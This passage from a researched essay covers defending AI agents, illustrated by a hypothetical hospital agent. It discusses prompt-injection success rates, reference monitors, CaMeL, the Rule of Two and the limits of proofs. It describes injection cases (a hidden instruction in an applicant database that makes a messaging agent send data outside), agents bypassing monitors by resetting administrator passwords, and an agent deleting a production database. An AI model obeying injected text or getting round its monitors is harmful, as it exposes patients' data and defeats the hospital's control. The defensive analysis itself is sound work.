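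OpenAI's automated tests gave lower failure rates. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for Sol. If attempts were independent, Astra's 0.21% failure rate would mean about a 3% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, well below the 8.5% that Gray Swan measured with different attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* says that such percentages measure how often attempts succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

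The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, withstood all 200 attacks in a coding test. When the model worked through a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one breach in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Anthropic's July figures for two later models also vary by setting. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

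| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Screen control | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Web browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

A more capable model is not necessarily harder to fool. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Anthropic's powerful Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5. The trend is also less smooth than the table suggests, since Opus 4.6 had a perfect score in coding and its successor Opus 4.8 did not. Either the newer model was easier to fool or the attacker had improved, and the published numbers are not enough to tell which.

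The zero in the last row is the basis for The Decoder's article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But by the rule of three, zero breaches in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.3%, and that assumes future attacks resemble the ones in the test, which they may not. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a commissioned test of the automatic safety check in Anthropic's Claude Code found no successful attacks in 72 scenarios run ten times each, and that the researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts.

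Simon Willison, writing about what appears to be the same case, accepted a reader's correction that it wasn't classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a planted instruction. So a low prompt injection rate, even if accurate, measures only one of the ways hostile material can mislead an agent.

### Is 99% a failing grade?

Willison has long argued that 99% is a failing grade in security. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* he criticises products that promise to catch "95% of attacks", which he says would be a clear failure for a web application. He reasons that security differs from most engineering because attackers look for the gaps that remain and keep using whatever works. A spell-checker that misses 1% of errors is excellent because nobody is trying to get errors past it. If attempts are independent, a filter that stops 95% of attacks is more likely than not to have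 let one through by the 14th attempt, and a filter that stops 99% by the 69th.

The comparison with web applications is slightly unfair, because web developers have parameterised queries and can reasonably demand perfection. Defenders usually have no perfect option. Locks, passwords and spam filters all fail sometimes, so organisations also make attacks harder, try to notice them early and limit what an intruder can reach. The NCSC post recommends a similar approach for language models, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft combining prevention with detection and limits on impact.

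Detection makes a large difference to the arithmetic. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed attempt has a probability $d$ of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

With $p$ at 1% and no detection, a patient attacker always gets in eventually. If the hospital notices one failed attempt in ten, the attacker's chance of getting in before being noticed falls to 9%, and if it notices half of them, to 2%. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so defenders can look for the failed tool calls. Anthropic points out that real attackers don't know the details of their target and risk discovery each time they try.

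Some evidence for this comes from outside the laboratory. Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract secrets from his assistant by email. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, even though the assistant ran on Opus 4.6, the model that did so badly at screen control. The attempts were not discreet, since the volume of messages got his Google account suspended. But the challenge had a single target and a single goal. The assistant also had explicit orders never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email, and a hospital agent would be of little use if it refused to act on anything it read.

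Probabilistic defences are easiest to justify where attackers have to practise on the real target and a successful attack does limited damage. An agent that sorts incoming email but can't send any is a good example. If an injection makes it misfile a message once a month, staff can put the message back, and halving the attack success rate halves the number of messages they have to put back.

Willison's argument is stronger where attackers can practise elsewhere. Anyone can buy access to the commercial model inside the hospital agent and test attacks on it privately. If an attacker arrives with an attack that works 70% of the time, and retries until it succeeds or a failure is noticed, then noticing half of the failures still leaves an 82% chance of a breach. Attackers can also spread their attempts. If they send one email to each of 1,000 hospitals, and each email has a 1% chance of working,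 they can expect ten successes on average, while no hospital sees more than one suspicious message. Even an expensive attack can be worthwhile if the target is valuable enough. Nasr and colleagues distinguish a good cipher, which no existing computer could break, from a defence that a cluster of graphics chips could break in a day. Criminals hoping to extort a hospital network could afford that much computing.

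The hospital can still use a failure rate as one factor in a larger estimate. Suppose one serious attacker targets it each year and has a 2% chance of taking control of the agent. That is one hijacking every 50 years, so to stay within its limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years, the hospital must ensure that no more than one hijacking in 200 becomes a catastrophe. It can reduce that proportion by restricting what the agent can do, whatever text the agent has read, but it can't control how many attackers target it. If criminals learn of an attack that works on this agent, the hospital could face 50 attackers in a year instead of one, and their chance of success would no longer be 2%.

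## What can be proved about an agent whose every action is checked?

Suppose the hospital puts a small program between its agent and its tools, and the program refuses every request to delete a backup. The backups then survive whether the agent tries to delete them once in 10 billion actions or on every action. The hospital doesn't need to know the agent's failure rate, and an attacker gains nothing by searching for the input that makes the agent fail most often.

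In symbols, let $Y$ be the set of everything the model could possibly output, and $M(y)$ the action, if any, that the checking program runs when the output is $y$. The hospital wants to prove that

$$M(y) \text{ is never a forbidden action, for every } y \in Y$$

This statement covers every $y$, good or bad, so it contains no probability, unlike a failure rate, which describes how often the model produces a bad $y$. To prove it, the hospital has to examine only $M$, which may be a few hundred lines of ordinary code. The proof does not show whether the agent does useful work.

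### Reference monitors and least privilege

Security engineers call a program like this a reference monitor. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described the idea for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anyone with a legitimate login could write a program, and some of those people might be malicious. The Air Force was in much the same position as a company whose agent holds legitimate credentials and might request anything. Anderson's panel set three requirements:

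- The monitor must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the monitor can switch it off.
- The monitor must check every access. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same requirements.
- The monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Honeywell's GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed the size requirement because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. A second language model that reviews the agent's actions also fails, since nobody can completely analyse its billions of parameters. It may catch many mistakes, but it can't support a proof.

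The panel doubted the value of "tiger teams", groups of experts who try to break into a system. If a team gets in, the owners learn about some of the flaws. If it doesn't, they still don't know whether the system is secure. (In 1972 the panel knew of no team that had failed.)

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) added principles for designing such systems. The best known, least privilege, is that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The hospital agent needs permission to change patches, accounts and firewall rules, but not to run any command. If it has no credentials for the backup store and no way to obtain them, the hospital has little left to prove about backups.

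Saltzer and Schroeder also advised listing what a program may do instead of what it may not. If the hospital leaves a harmless tool off the permitted list, the agent's request fails and somebody notices that day. With a list of forbidden tools, the hospital might not notice that it left out a dangerous one until the agent uses it.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond any monitor, however well its programmers write it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program's steps as they happen and can halt the program before its next step. A monitor like this can't see what the program will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation happens at a definite point in a run. Once a run has passed that point, nothing the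 program does afterwards can put it right. If $P$ is the set of acceptable runs, $\sigma$ a run, $\sigma[..i]$ its first $i$ steps and $\tau$ any continuation, then

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \tau : \;\, \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P$$

"Never delete a backup" is a safety property because a run violates it at the moment of deletion. "Install every critical patch eventually" is not a safety property, because however long the agent has neglected a patch, it could still install it later, so no moment counts as the violation.

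A deadline supplies such a moment, but it doesn't make the rule enforceable. If the rule is to install critical patches within 24 hours, a monitor that can only halt the agent can't stop time from passing or install the patch itself. So Schneider's monitors can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them.

Confidentiality poses a different problem, because a monitor observes only one run and whether a message leaks information depends on what the agent would have sent in other runs. Suppose the agent reads a patient's record and then sends a supplier a message containing only the word "yes". The message reveals the diagnosis if the agent would have sent "no" for a patient with a different one. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example, which forbids a program from sending anything after it has read a file. That rule prevents the leak but also blocks harmless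 messages. At the extreme, a monitor could satisfy every safety property by refusing every action, but this would make the agent useless.

Most of the hospital's worst cases are specific actions, such as deleting a database, shutting down a server or opening the firewall. A monitor can block all of these if it recognises them. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that a rule against sending has to cover them all. Covering them all gets harder as an agent's powers get broader. A monitor can do much less about an agent that stops installing updates to keep uptime high, because there is no action to block.

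Rules combine easily. If the hospital runs one monitor for backups and another for the firewall, and an action goes ahead only when both permit it, the pair enforces both rules. Each monitor can then stay small enough to check.

### A policy for the hospital agent

Suppose the hospital sets two rules. The agent may change at most five different hosts (servers or other computers) in any 60 minutes, and it may never touch a backup system.

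The agent has no credentials for changing hosts and has to send each request to the monitor, which does. The monitor keeps a fixed list $B$ of backup systems and a record of which hosts the agent has changed in the last 60 minutes, with the times. The agent can't edit either of them. When the agent asks to change a host $h$, the monitor does the following:

1. Remove every entry that is 60 or more minutes old from the record.
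2. Refuse if $h$ is in $B$.
3. Refuse if $h$ is not in the record and the record already contains five different hosts.
4. Otherwise, add $h$ and the time to the record, then make the change.

The monitor finishes these steps for one request before starting the next. If it handled two at once, it might see four hosts in the record each time and approve both requests, which would make six.

Here is one morning's work.

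| Time | Request | Different hosts in the record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Patch server A | 0 | Permit |
| 09:05 | Patch server B | 1 | Permit |
| 09:10 | Patch server C | 2 | Permit |
| 09:20 | Patch server D | 3 | Permit |
| 09:30 | Patch server E | 4 | Permit |
| 09:40 | Restart server C | 5 | Permit, since C is already in the record |
| 09:45 | Patch server F | 5 | Refuse |
| 09:50 | Delete an old copy on a backup system | 5 | Refuse |
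| 10:01 | Patch server F | 4 | Permit, since A has left the record |

To show that the rules always hold, let $H_t$ be the set of hosts that the agent has changed in the 60 minutes up to time $t$. The hospital wants to prove an invariant, meaning a statement that is true at every moment:

$$|H_t| \le 5 \quad\text{and}\quad H_t \cap B = \emptyset$$

The proof, by induction, shows that the invariant is true at the start and that no step can make it false. Before the first request, $H_t$ is empty, so the invariant is true. Suppose it is true when a request arrives. If the monitor refuses the request, the agent changes nothing. If the monitor permits a change to a host already in the record, the set gains no new member. If it permits a change to a new host, step 3 ensures that the record held at most four others, so there are now at most five, and step 2 ensures that the new host is not a backup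 system. Between requests, hosts can only leave the set. The invariant is therefore true after any number of requests.

The proof doesn't refer to the model, so it holds even if the agent is confused, hijacked or deliberately hostile, or if the supplier replaces the model every month. The hospital doesn't have to test the agent to establish the invariant, whereas testing against its overall limit would take 22 billion actions. The hospital still needs to check that the monitor's code follows the four steps and that the agent can't bypass the monitor.

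The invariant also limits how much repair work the agent can cause, because the agent can change at most ten hosts in any two hours. If staff notice a problem within that time, and each host takes one technician four hours to restore from an intact backup, two technicians can restore all ten in 20 hours.

This protection slows the agent down. At five hosts an hour, patching a network of 3,000 hosts would take 25 days. During a malware outbreak, the hospital would want to go faster, so somebody would have to raise the limit. The rules also permit some very harmful changes. The agent could switch off the login server as one of its five hosts, unless the hospital writes another rule to protect it.

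### Policy languages and automatic provers

Progent and AgentSpec, two research projects from 2025, provide languages for writing rules about an agent's tool calls, so programmers don't have to write each monitor from scratch. In Progent, an operator specifies which tools the agent may use and with which arguments. For example, the operator can allow a payment tool only for amounts below a certain sum. An AgentSpec rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response.

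In either language, a blocking rule stops a call whenever its condition is true, regardless of why the model made the call. AgentSpec also allows weaker responses, such as having the model reconsider, which depend on the model's judgement. Researchers can measure how many attacks or accidents a set of rules prevents in a benchmark, but the result applies to those rules and that benchmark, and an operator with different rules could get a very different result from the same software.

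Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, have an automatic prover check each action. The agent must submit its request as a record with fixed fields, which ordinary code translates into logical and arithmetical constraints. A program called a solver then checks whether the constraints are consistent with the current state and the operator's rules, and if they aren't, the action doesn't run. This mechanism needs only ordinary constraint checking, although the paper presents it as an application of deep limits on logical reasoning and refers to Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

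The main theorem has the same form as the proof for the hospital. If the starting state satisfies the rules and every action passes through the checker, then every later state satisfies them too. Wu and colleagues prove this for a model they treat as a superhuman enemy that knows all the rules. They assume that the model can't bypass the checker or alter the rules, and that the record accurately describes everything the action will do.

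The faithfulness assumption matters because the solver checks only whether there is some way for the request, the state and the rules to all be true together. Suppose the agent asks to patch "all hosts labelled test" and the record leaves the number of hosts open. The solver can satisfy a five-host limit by setting the number to three, even if there are forty. Wu and colleagues avoid this by fixing the value of every parameter before the check. It would be safer to have the solver search for a case in which the action breaks a rule, and to permit the action only if no such case exists.

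Wu and colleagues also tested a prototype. In one scenario, an agent tried to evade a bank transfer limit by splitting a large payment into small ones. A checker that considers each payment separately would miss this, but theirs kept a running state, as the hospital's monitor does when it records hosts. No attack succeeded, the checker blocked no legitimate transfers, and the core calculation took an average of 0.44 milliseconds. Wu and colleagues describe their experiments as illustrations, not statistical evidence. The security claim depends on the theorem and its assumptions, while the tests show that the checker is fast and worked as designed in a few cases.

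### When refusing an action isn't safe

If a monitor blocks an agent from patching a server, the server stays as it was. But an aircraft keeps moving after a monitor blocks the autopilot's latest command, so blocking commands isn't enough to keep it safe. Control engineers deal with this using the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It pairs a complex, unverified controller with a simple one that engineers can analyse fully, and a switch selects which one is in control.

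Let $x$ be the current state of the machine and $f(x,u)$ its state after command $u$. Engineers work out a set $R$ of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The switch passes on a command from the complex controller only if

$$f(x,u) \in R$$

Otherwise the simple controller takes over, which keeps the machine inside $R$ by the definition of $R$. The machine therefore never leaves $R$, by the same kind of induction as before. The proof would be the same if the complex controller were a language model.

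The hospital could use this approach for its firewall. Before the agent applies new rules, a short script saves the old ones. Five minutes later, the script puts the old rules back unless a test confirms that clinicians can still log in. The hospital can prove that the old rules will return if the test fails, but it can only measure through drills whether that would restore service.

The full Simplex proof requires an accurate $f$. Physics provides one for an aircraft, but nobody has equations that predict how a hospital network will respond to a change. Some actions also have no recovery. If the new firewall rules let an intruder copy patients' records during those five minutes, restoring the old rules won't delete the intruder's copies.

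### CaMeL

None of the monitors described so far checks where a request came from. If a forged notice from a software supplier leads the agent to request opening a firewall port for a particular address, that request might look exactly like one an administrator wanted. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) addresses this by separating the choice of actions from the reading of untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design and extends it.

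CaMeL uses two language models. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the data, and writes a short program to carry the request out. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. If an administrator asks the hospital agent to install whatever version the supplier's latest notice recommends, the privileged model might write:

```
notice  = read_latest_notice("supplier")
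version = quarantined_model("Which version does this recommend?", notice)
install(version, hosts="test servers")
```

An attacker could add a sentence to the notice telling the agent to switch off the firewall. Even if this fools the quarantined model, the model can only return a value for `version`, and no line of the program calls the firewall tool. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, likewise finds that in the two-model pattern CaMeL builds on, an injection can't add a tool call to a fixed plan and can only make an answer wrong.

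A wrong answer can still do damage, for example if the notice recommends an old version with a known flaw. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels against rules before each tool call. It would refuse this installation only if someone had written a rule to prevent it, such as one requiring version numbers to come from the hospital's own approved list.

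The labels can also miss some leaks. If the program does one thing when an answer is 1 and another when it is 0, an outsider who can see which thing happened learns the answer without receiving any labelled value. CaMeL has a strict mode that is meant to close this gap by also labelling values affected by such choices. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), information can also leak through the branch that a program does not take, and CaMeL has no general theorem proving that its tracking is sound. CaMeL's developers called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for future work. The guarantee against added actions is therefore stronger than the guarantee against leaks.

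It also requires that the quarantined model not control any part of the sequence of actions, according to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). For some tasks, such as "Read this ticket and do what it asks", the privileged model can't decide what to do without seeing the untrusted content. A help desk receives many such tickets, so CaMeL suits the hospital's scheduled patching better than its support requests.

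### What CaMeL costs

The separation makes agents less capable because the privileged model has to write its program without seeing the data. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the loss on 112 professional tasks in which a main agent delegated work to four specialised ones. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They measured these losses after adding an exact description of each tool's output format, which the privileged model needs to plan.

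These figures don't include the effect of label-checking rules, because Peters-Gill and colleagues switched none on. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its rules on 97 tasks involving office work, banking, messaging and travel, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Even without attacks, CaMeL completed only 49 tasks and blocked 26. The other 22 failed because the model's plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might have avoided.

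Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. They asked a main agent to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague. The database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. This instruction didn't change the main agent's plan, but the agent pasted the summary, hidden instruction included, into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the extra email.

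They prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more CaMeL agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes this data between agents through a separate channel that bypasses the receiving agent's privileged model. It lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

They then ran 949 attacked tasks on each model.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Each agent with CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
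|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On their own, the zeros in the last column would be weak evidence. Each is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%, and GPT-5.5 scored zero with no protection, which suggests that the attacks were not very strong. Multi-CaMeL deserves more trust than an unprotected GPT-5.5 because of the argument that no text from a tool can enter an agent's instructions. A better attacker might well defeat GPT-5.5's training, but could add an action under multi-CaMeL only by finding an error in the code or in the argument's assumptions.

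Software can also inspect CaMeL's programs before they run. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts each program into a diagram of every path the program could take and checks the paths against the operator's rules. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns it to the privileged model, which can try to write a better plan. One rule in the paper requires human approval before the agent isolates a computer from the network. Another requires the agent to resolve or escalate every ticket it opens.

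Schneider's monitors can't enforce the ticket rule, because a ticket that is open now might be closed later. CaMeLoT can check it, because the whole plan is available in advance. The result applies only to the plan, so the ticket will stay open if the ticketing system crashes halfway through execution.

In a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that Nikolaou and colleagues had written, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express, so the difference shows what kinds of rule CaMeLoT adds, not how often it would prevent harm. CaMeLoT also can't replace CaMeL's checks during a run, because it could fully reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 security rules. Most of the other six depend on facts that nobody knows until the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file.

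### Meta's Rule of Two

An organisation that can't rebuild its agents around CaMeL can use a much simpler rule, which Meta published on October 31, 2025. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) begins with an email assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches its owner's inbox and sends replies. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* lists the three properties that make such an agent dangerous in combination:

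- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have at most two of these in any session. If it needs all three, it should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces Meta's wording, which presents the rule as necessary only until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

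The Rule of Two is design advice, and Meta offers no theorem for it. It can still lead to a guarantee if the operator enforces the absence of the third property. For example, an agent with no tool for changing or sending anything can't do either, whatever it reads. But the rule's diagram overstates the protection by labeling every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads strangers' email and can send its own could still be hijacked into sending fraudulent messages from the hospital's address, even without access to sensitive systems.

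The rule also deals only with injection. It allows an agent that reads nothing untrustworthy to have the other two properties, and that agent could still delete a production database by mistake, as the agent at PocketOS did without any attacker.

The hospital agent has all three properties, so under the rule it would need supervision. The hospital could instead split it into two agents, one that reads suppliers' notices and support tickets and one that holds the credentials. But if the reading agent passed on its findings as free text, they could contain an injection, as in the messaging example. The hospital would have to restrict the handover to a few fixed fields, such as a patch number from an approved list.

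### What is in use in 2026

The oldest of these ideas are widely used. Schneider pointed out in 2000 that firewalls and most operating system security mechanisms are monitors of the kind he analysed, and a hospital already has many of them. Applying them to an agent can be as simple as giving it its own account with few permissions.

The published evidence for the newer designs comes mostly from research. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT on Google's public code for CaMeL. Their paper and the one by Peters-Gill and colleagues both report results from benchmarks and simulations, not from companies that rely on the software. Wu and colleagues tested a prototype in simulated environments.

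Suppliers do recommend the general approach. OpenAI advises companies that controls on what an agent may do must keep working when the agent is mistaken or misaligned, but this advice doesn't show how many companies follow it. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, reports that businesses already use agents that can read private data, process untrusted content and communicate externally. Such an agent breaks the Rule of Two unless somebody supervises it.

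## Do the proofs survive when the agent has broad powers?

The proof about the hospital's monitor works because the agent can request only a few kinds of change, and each request names the host it would affect. Suppose the hospital lets the agent write and run its own scripts on the servers it manages, as human administrators do. This makes the agent far more useful because it can deal with problems nobody planned for. But the monitor receives only a request to run a script on server A. The script might then log in to forty other servers, which would break the limit of five hosts an hour.

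A longer list of forbidden commands wouldn't help much, because a script can destroy a backup without using a delete command. It could overwrite the backup with zeros, encrypt it and discard the key, or cut the retention period to zero days so that the backup software deletes it. It could also assemble a forbidden command from fragments while running, so that the command never appears in the script's text.

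### Predicting what a program will do

If the hospital has the monitor analyse each script before running it, Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits how well that can work. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually finish or run for ever. Rice extended this result to any question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

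A version of the argument applies to the hospital. Suppose somebody built a checker that could always tell whether a script would delete a backup. An engineer could take any program Q that only performs a calculation, and write this script:

```
run Q
delete the backup
```

The script deletes the backup if Q finishes, and otherwise never reaches the second line. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether Q finishes. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every Q, so the checker can't exist.

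Any real checker of arbitrary scripts must approve some harmful ones, refuse some harmless ones or sometimes fail to answer. The hospital can choose which of these failures to accept. If the monitor refuses every script it can't prove harmless, the backups are safe, but the agent can't run some useful scripts.

The theorem doesn't rule out proving that one particular script is harmless. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro points out in a comment on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't have to verify software in general, because they can design their own software to be verifiable. The hospital could give the agent a small scripting language that limits how many times each loop can repeat and allows only approved commands. Every script would then finish, and a checker could work through all the script's possible steps, though perhaps slowly.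 But the agent couldn't run a supplier's repair tool or write a fix that needs an unapproved command.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a barrier at the point where the damage would happen. If the backup store blocks all changes and deletions for 30 days after each copy, no matter who requests them, nobody has to predict what a script will do. The agent can run any code, and last night's copy will survive. But the hospital needs a barrier like this for every harmful effect it wants to prevent, and an agent with broader powers can cause more of them.

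### Whether a permission can spread

The hospital agent manages accounts, so it can change who is allowed to do what. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether anyone can tell in advance where a permission might end up. They described a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other object, and permissions in the cells. Each command checks that certain permissions are present and then makes a fixed series of changes to the table, such as creating a file or adding a permission. A permission leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't have it.

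They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind, whether a given permission can leak. Their proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. Each square of the machine's tape becomes a row of the table, the symbol on that square becomes a permission, and each move becomes a command. One permission appears only if the machine reaches its final state, so predicting that leak is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program finishes.

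Harrison and colleagues warned readers not to conclude too much from this. They wrote that people who verify operating systems only have to consider restricted or individual cases. They had an algorithm for systems in which each command makes a single change to the table. That restriction is severe, since creating a file and recording its owner already takes two changes. The question is also decidable if commands can make several changes but can't create anything, although the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* mentions a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, for which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size.

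In simple cases, an engineer can find the answer by reading the commands. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) gives an example in which nobody starts with permission to read a file, and the only command that grants this permission requires the giver to have it already. Nobody can ever obtain it, whatever order the commands run in. The hospital could treat backup rights similarly. If only a backup administrator can appoint another, an agent that isn't one seems to have no way of getting those rights.

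But the agent also resets passwords. It could reset a backup administrator's password, log in as that person and appoint itself. The table won't show this route unless somebody has entered "can reset the password of" as a permission. Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted people from the table before the analysis, because they could pass on a permission but are trusted not to. Here that would hide the leak, because the agent can log in as one of them. To close the route, the hospital would have to bar the agent from resetting administrators' passwords and have staff do it.

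### A harmful week of permitted actions

The narrower agent can't run scripts and has to obey the monitor's two rules: change at most five hosts in an hour, and never touch a backup system. The hospital encrypts its backups and keeps the keys on a separate server, which isn't on the list of backup systems because it holds no backups. The backup software makes a full copy every Sunday night and saves only the latest changes on other nights.

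| Day | What the agent does | Why | What staff can restore afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Replaces the encryption key | Hospital policy requires a new key every month | Everything |
| Tuesday | Deletes the old key | No running system has used it for a day | Monday night's changes |
| Wednesday | Updates the patient database | The supplier marked the update as urgent | Monday and Tuesday nights' changes |

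A fault in Wednesday's update damages the patient records. Sunday's full copy is intact, but nobody can decrypt it, and the later copies contain only two days of changes. The monitor worked correctly throughout, and the agent changed only one host a day and never touched a backup.

The hospital could have the monitor record which key each backup needs and refuse to delete a key that a backup still needs. That closes this route, but somebody has to think of the route first. If the agent has 20 kinds of action, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten actions, far too many to review.

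A rule about the condition the hospital needs to preserve is usually better. For example, the monitor could allow a database update only if an automatic test had rebuilt the patient records from backups on a spare server that morning. This rule would have blocked Wednesday's update regardless of how the backups became useless.

Network engineers already have checks of this kind. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services, describes mature tools for testing whether a change would break connections or violate a policy. The survey cautions that carrying out a change can cause temporary violations even if the new configuration is correct. For example, if the agent moves the laboratory's traffic to a new firewall and removes the old route before the new one works, the laboratory loses its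 connection until the new route is working.

Bilal and colleagues surveyed work published up to August 2026 and found fairly strong evidence for agents that only read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations.

### The gap between a rule and what the operator means

The hospital lost its records without breaking a rule because "never touch a backup" isn't quite what anybody there wanted. They wanted to be able to restore the records. Let $R$ be the set of situations that the agent can bring about, $F$ the situations that the rules forbid, and $H$ the situations that the hospital would consider harmful. The proof establishes the statement on the left, while the hospital needs the one on the right:

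$$R \cap F = \emptyset \qquad\qquad R \cap H = \emptyset$$

The proof gives the hospital the guarantee it needs only if every harmful situation is forbidden ($H \subseteq F$). Broader powers add situations to $R$, and some of these will be harmful in ways no rule covers. The hospital can forbid more situations, but this also rules out more useful work.

Experts can leave such a gap even in a mathematical definition. In 1976, Harrison and colleagues informally described a leak as a permission entering a place where it "did not exist before". Thirty years later, Tripunitara and Li pointed out that "before" could mean immediately before the command or when the system started. The 1976 paper's formal definition uses the first meaning, so it counts a leak whenever an administrator loses a permission and later gets it back. Tripunitara and Li think the second meaning, which would not count this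 as a leak, was most likely intended.

Harm to other people's systems is even harder to define. Another commenter on Dickson's essay imagines a program that exchanges ordinary messages with an old database server on the internet and accidentally triggers an unknown bug. A rule against this would have to describe every way the rest of the world might break. The operator could forbid the program to affect any outside system, but a hospital's agent needs to deal with suppliers and other hospitals.

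Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not just practical. Part of the argument is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because engineers solve many NP-complete problems in practice. The key deletion at the hospital would have been easy to check for, but nobody had thought to do so.

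### What a proof takes for granted

Even a proof of the right rule depends on assumptions. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what memory and devices each program can use. Its developers have a computer-checked proof that the kernel's code does what its specification requires. They also publish what they assume:

- The hardware works as documented and nobody has tampered with it.
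- The start-up code leaves the kernel in the correct initial state.
- A small amount of low-level code, including the code that manages the processor's caches, is correct.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are switched off, trusted or confined by other hardware.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every relevant channel. The developers acknowledge that it doesn't, since a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

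The proof also depends on the program that checked it, but proofs that only people have checked are riskier. In their proof about commands that make a single change, Harrison and colleagues wrongly assumed that deletions could never help a permission to leak. Tripunitara and Li found the mistake, which several textbooks had repeated, and supplied a new proof showing that the result itself was correct.

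For the hospital, the assumption most likely to fail is that the agent cannot bypass the monitor. A real network may have a supplier's remote-support connection, an administrator's password saved in an old script, or a forgotten maintenance port. If the agent can use any of these, it can make changes to hosts without going through the monitor.

The risk therefore depends on how likely the proof's assumptions are to be false. Suppose the hospital estimates a 1% chance that such a route exists and, if it does, a 10% chance each year that the agent or an attacker uses it to cause a catastrophe. The risk is then one in 1,000 a year, ten times the hospital's limit. These numbers are guesses. Staff can reduce the risk by searching for forgotten connections and stored passwords, but nobody can search a language model for its catastrophic mistakes in the same way.

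### Guaranteed Safe AI

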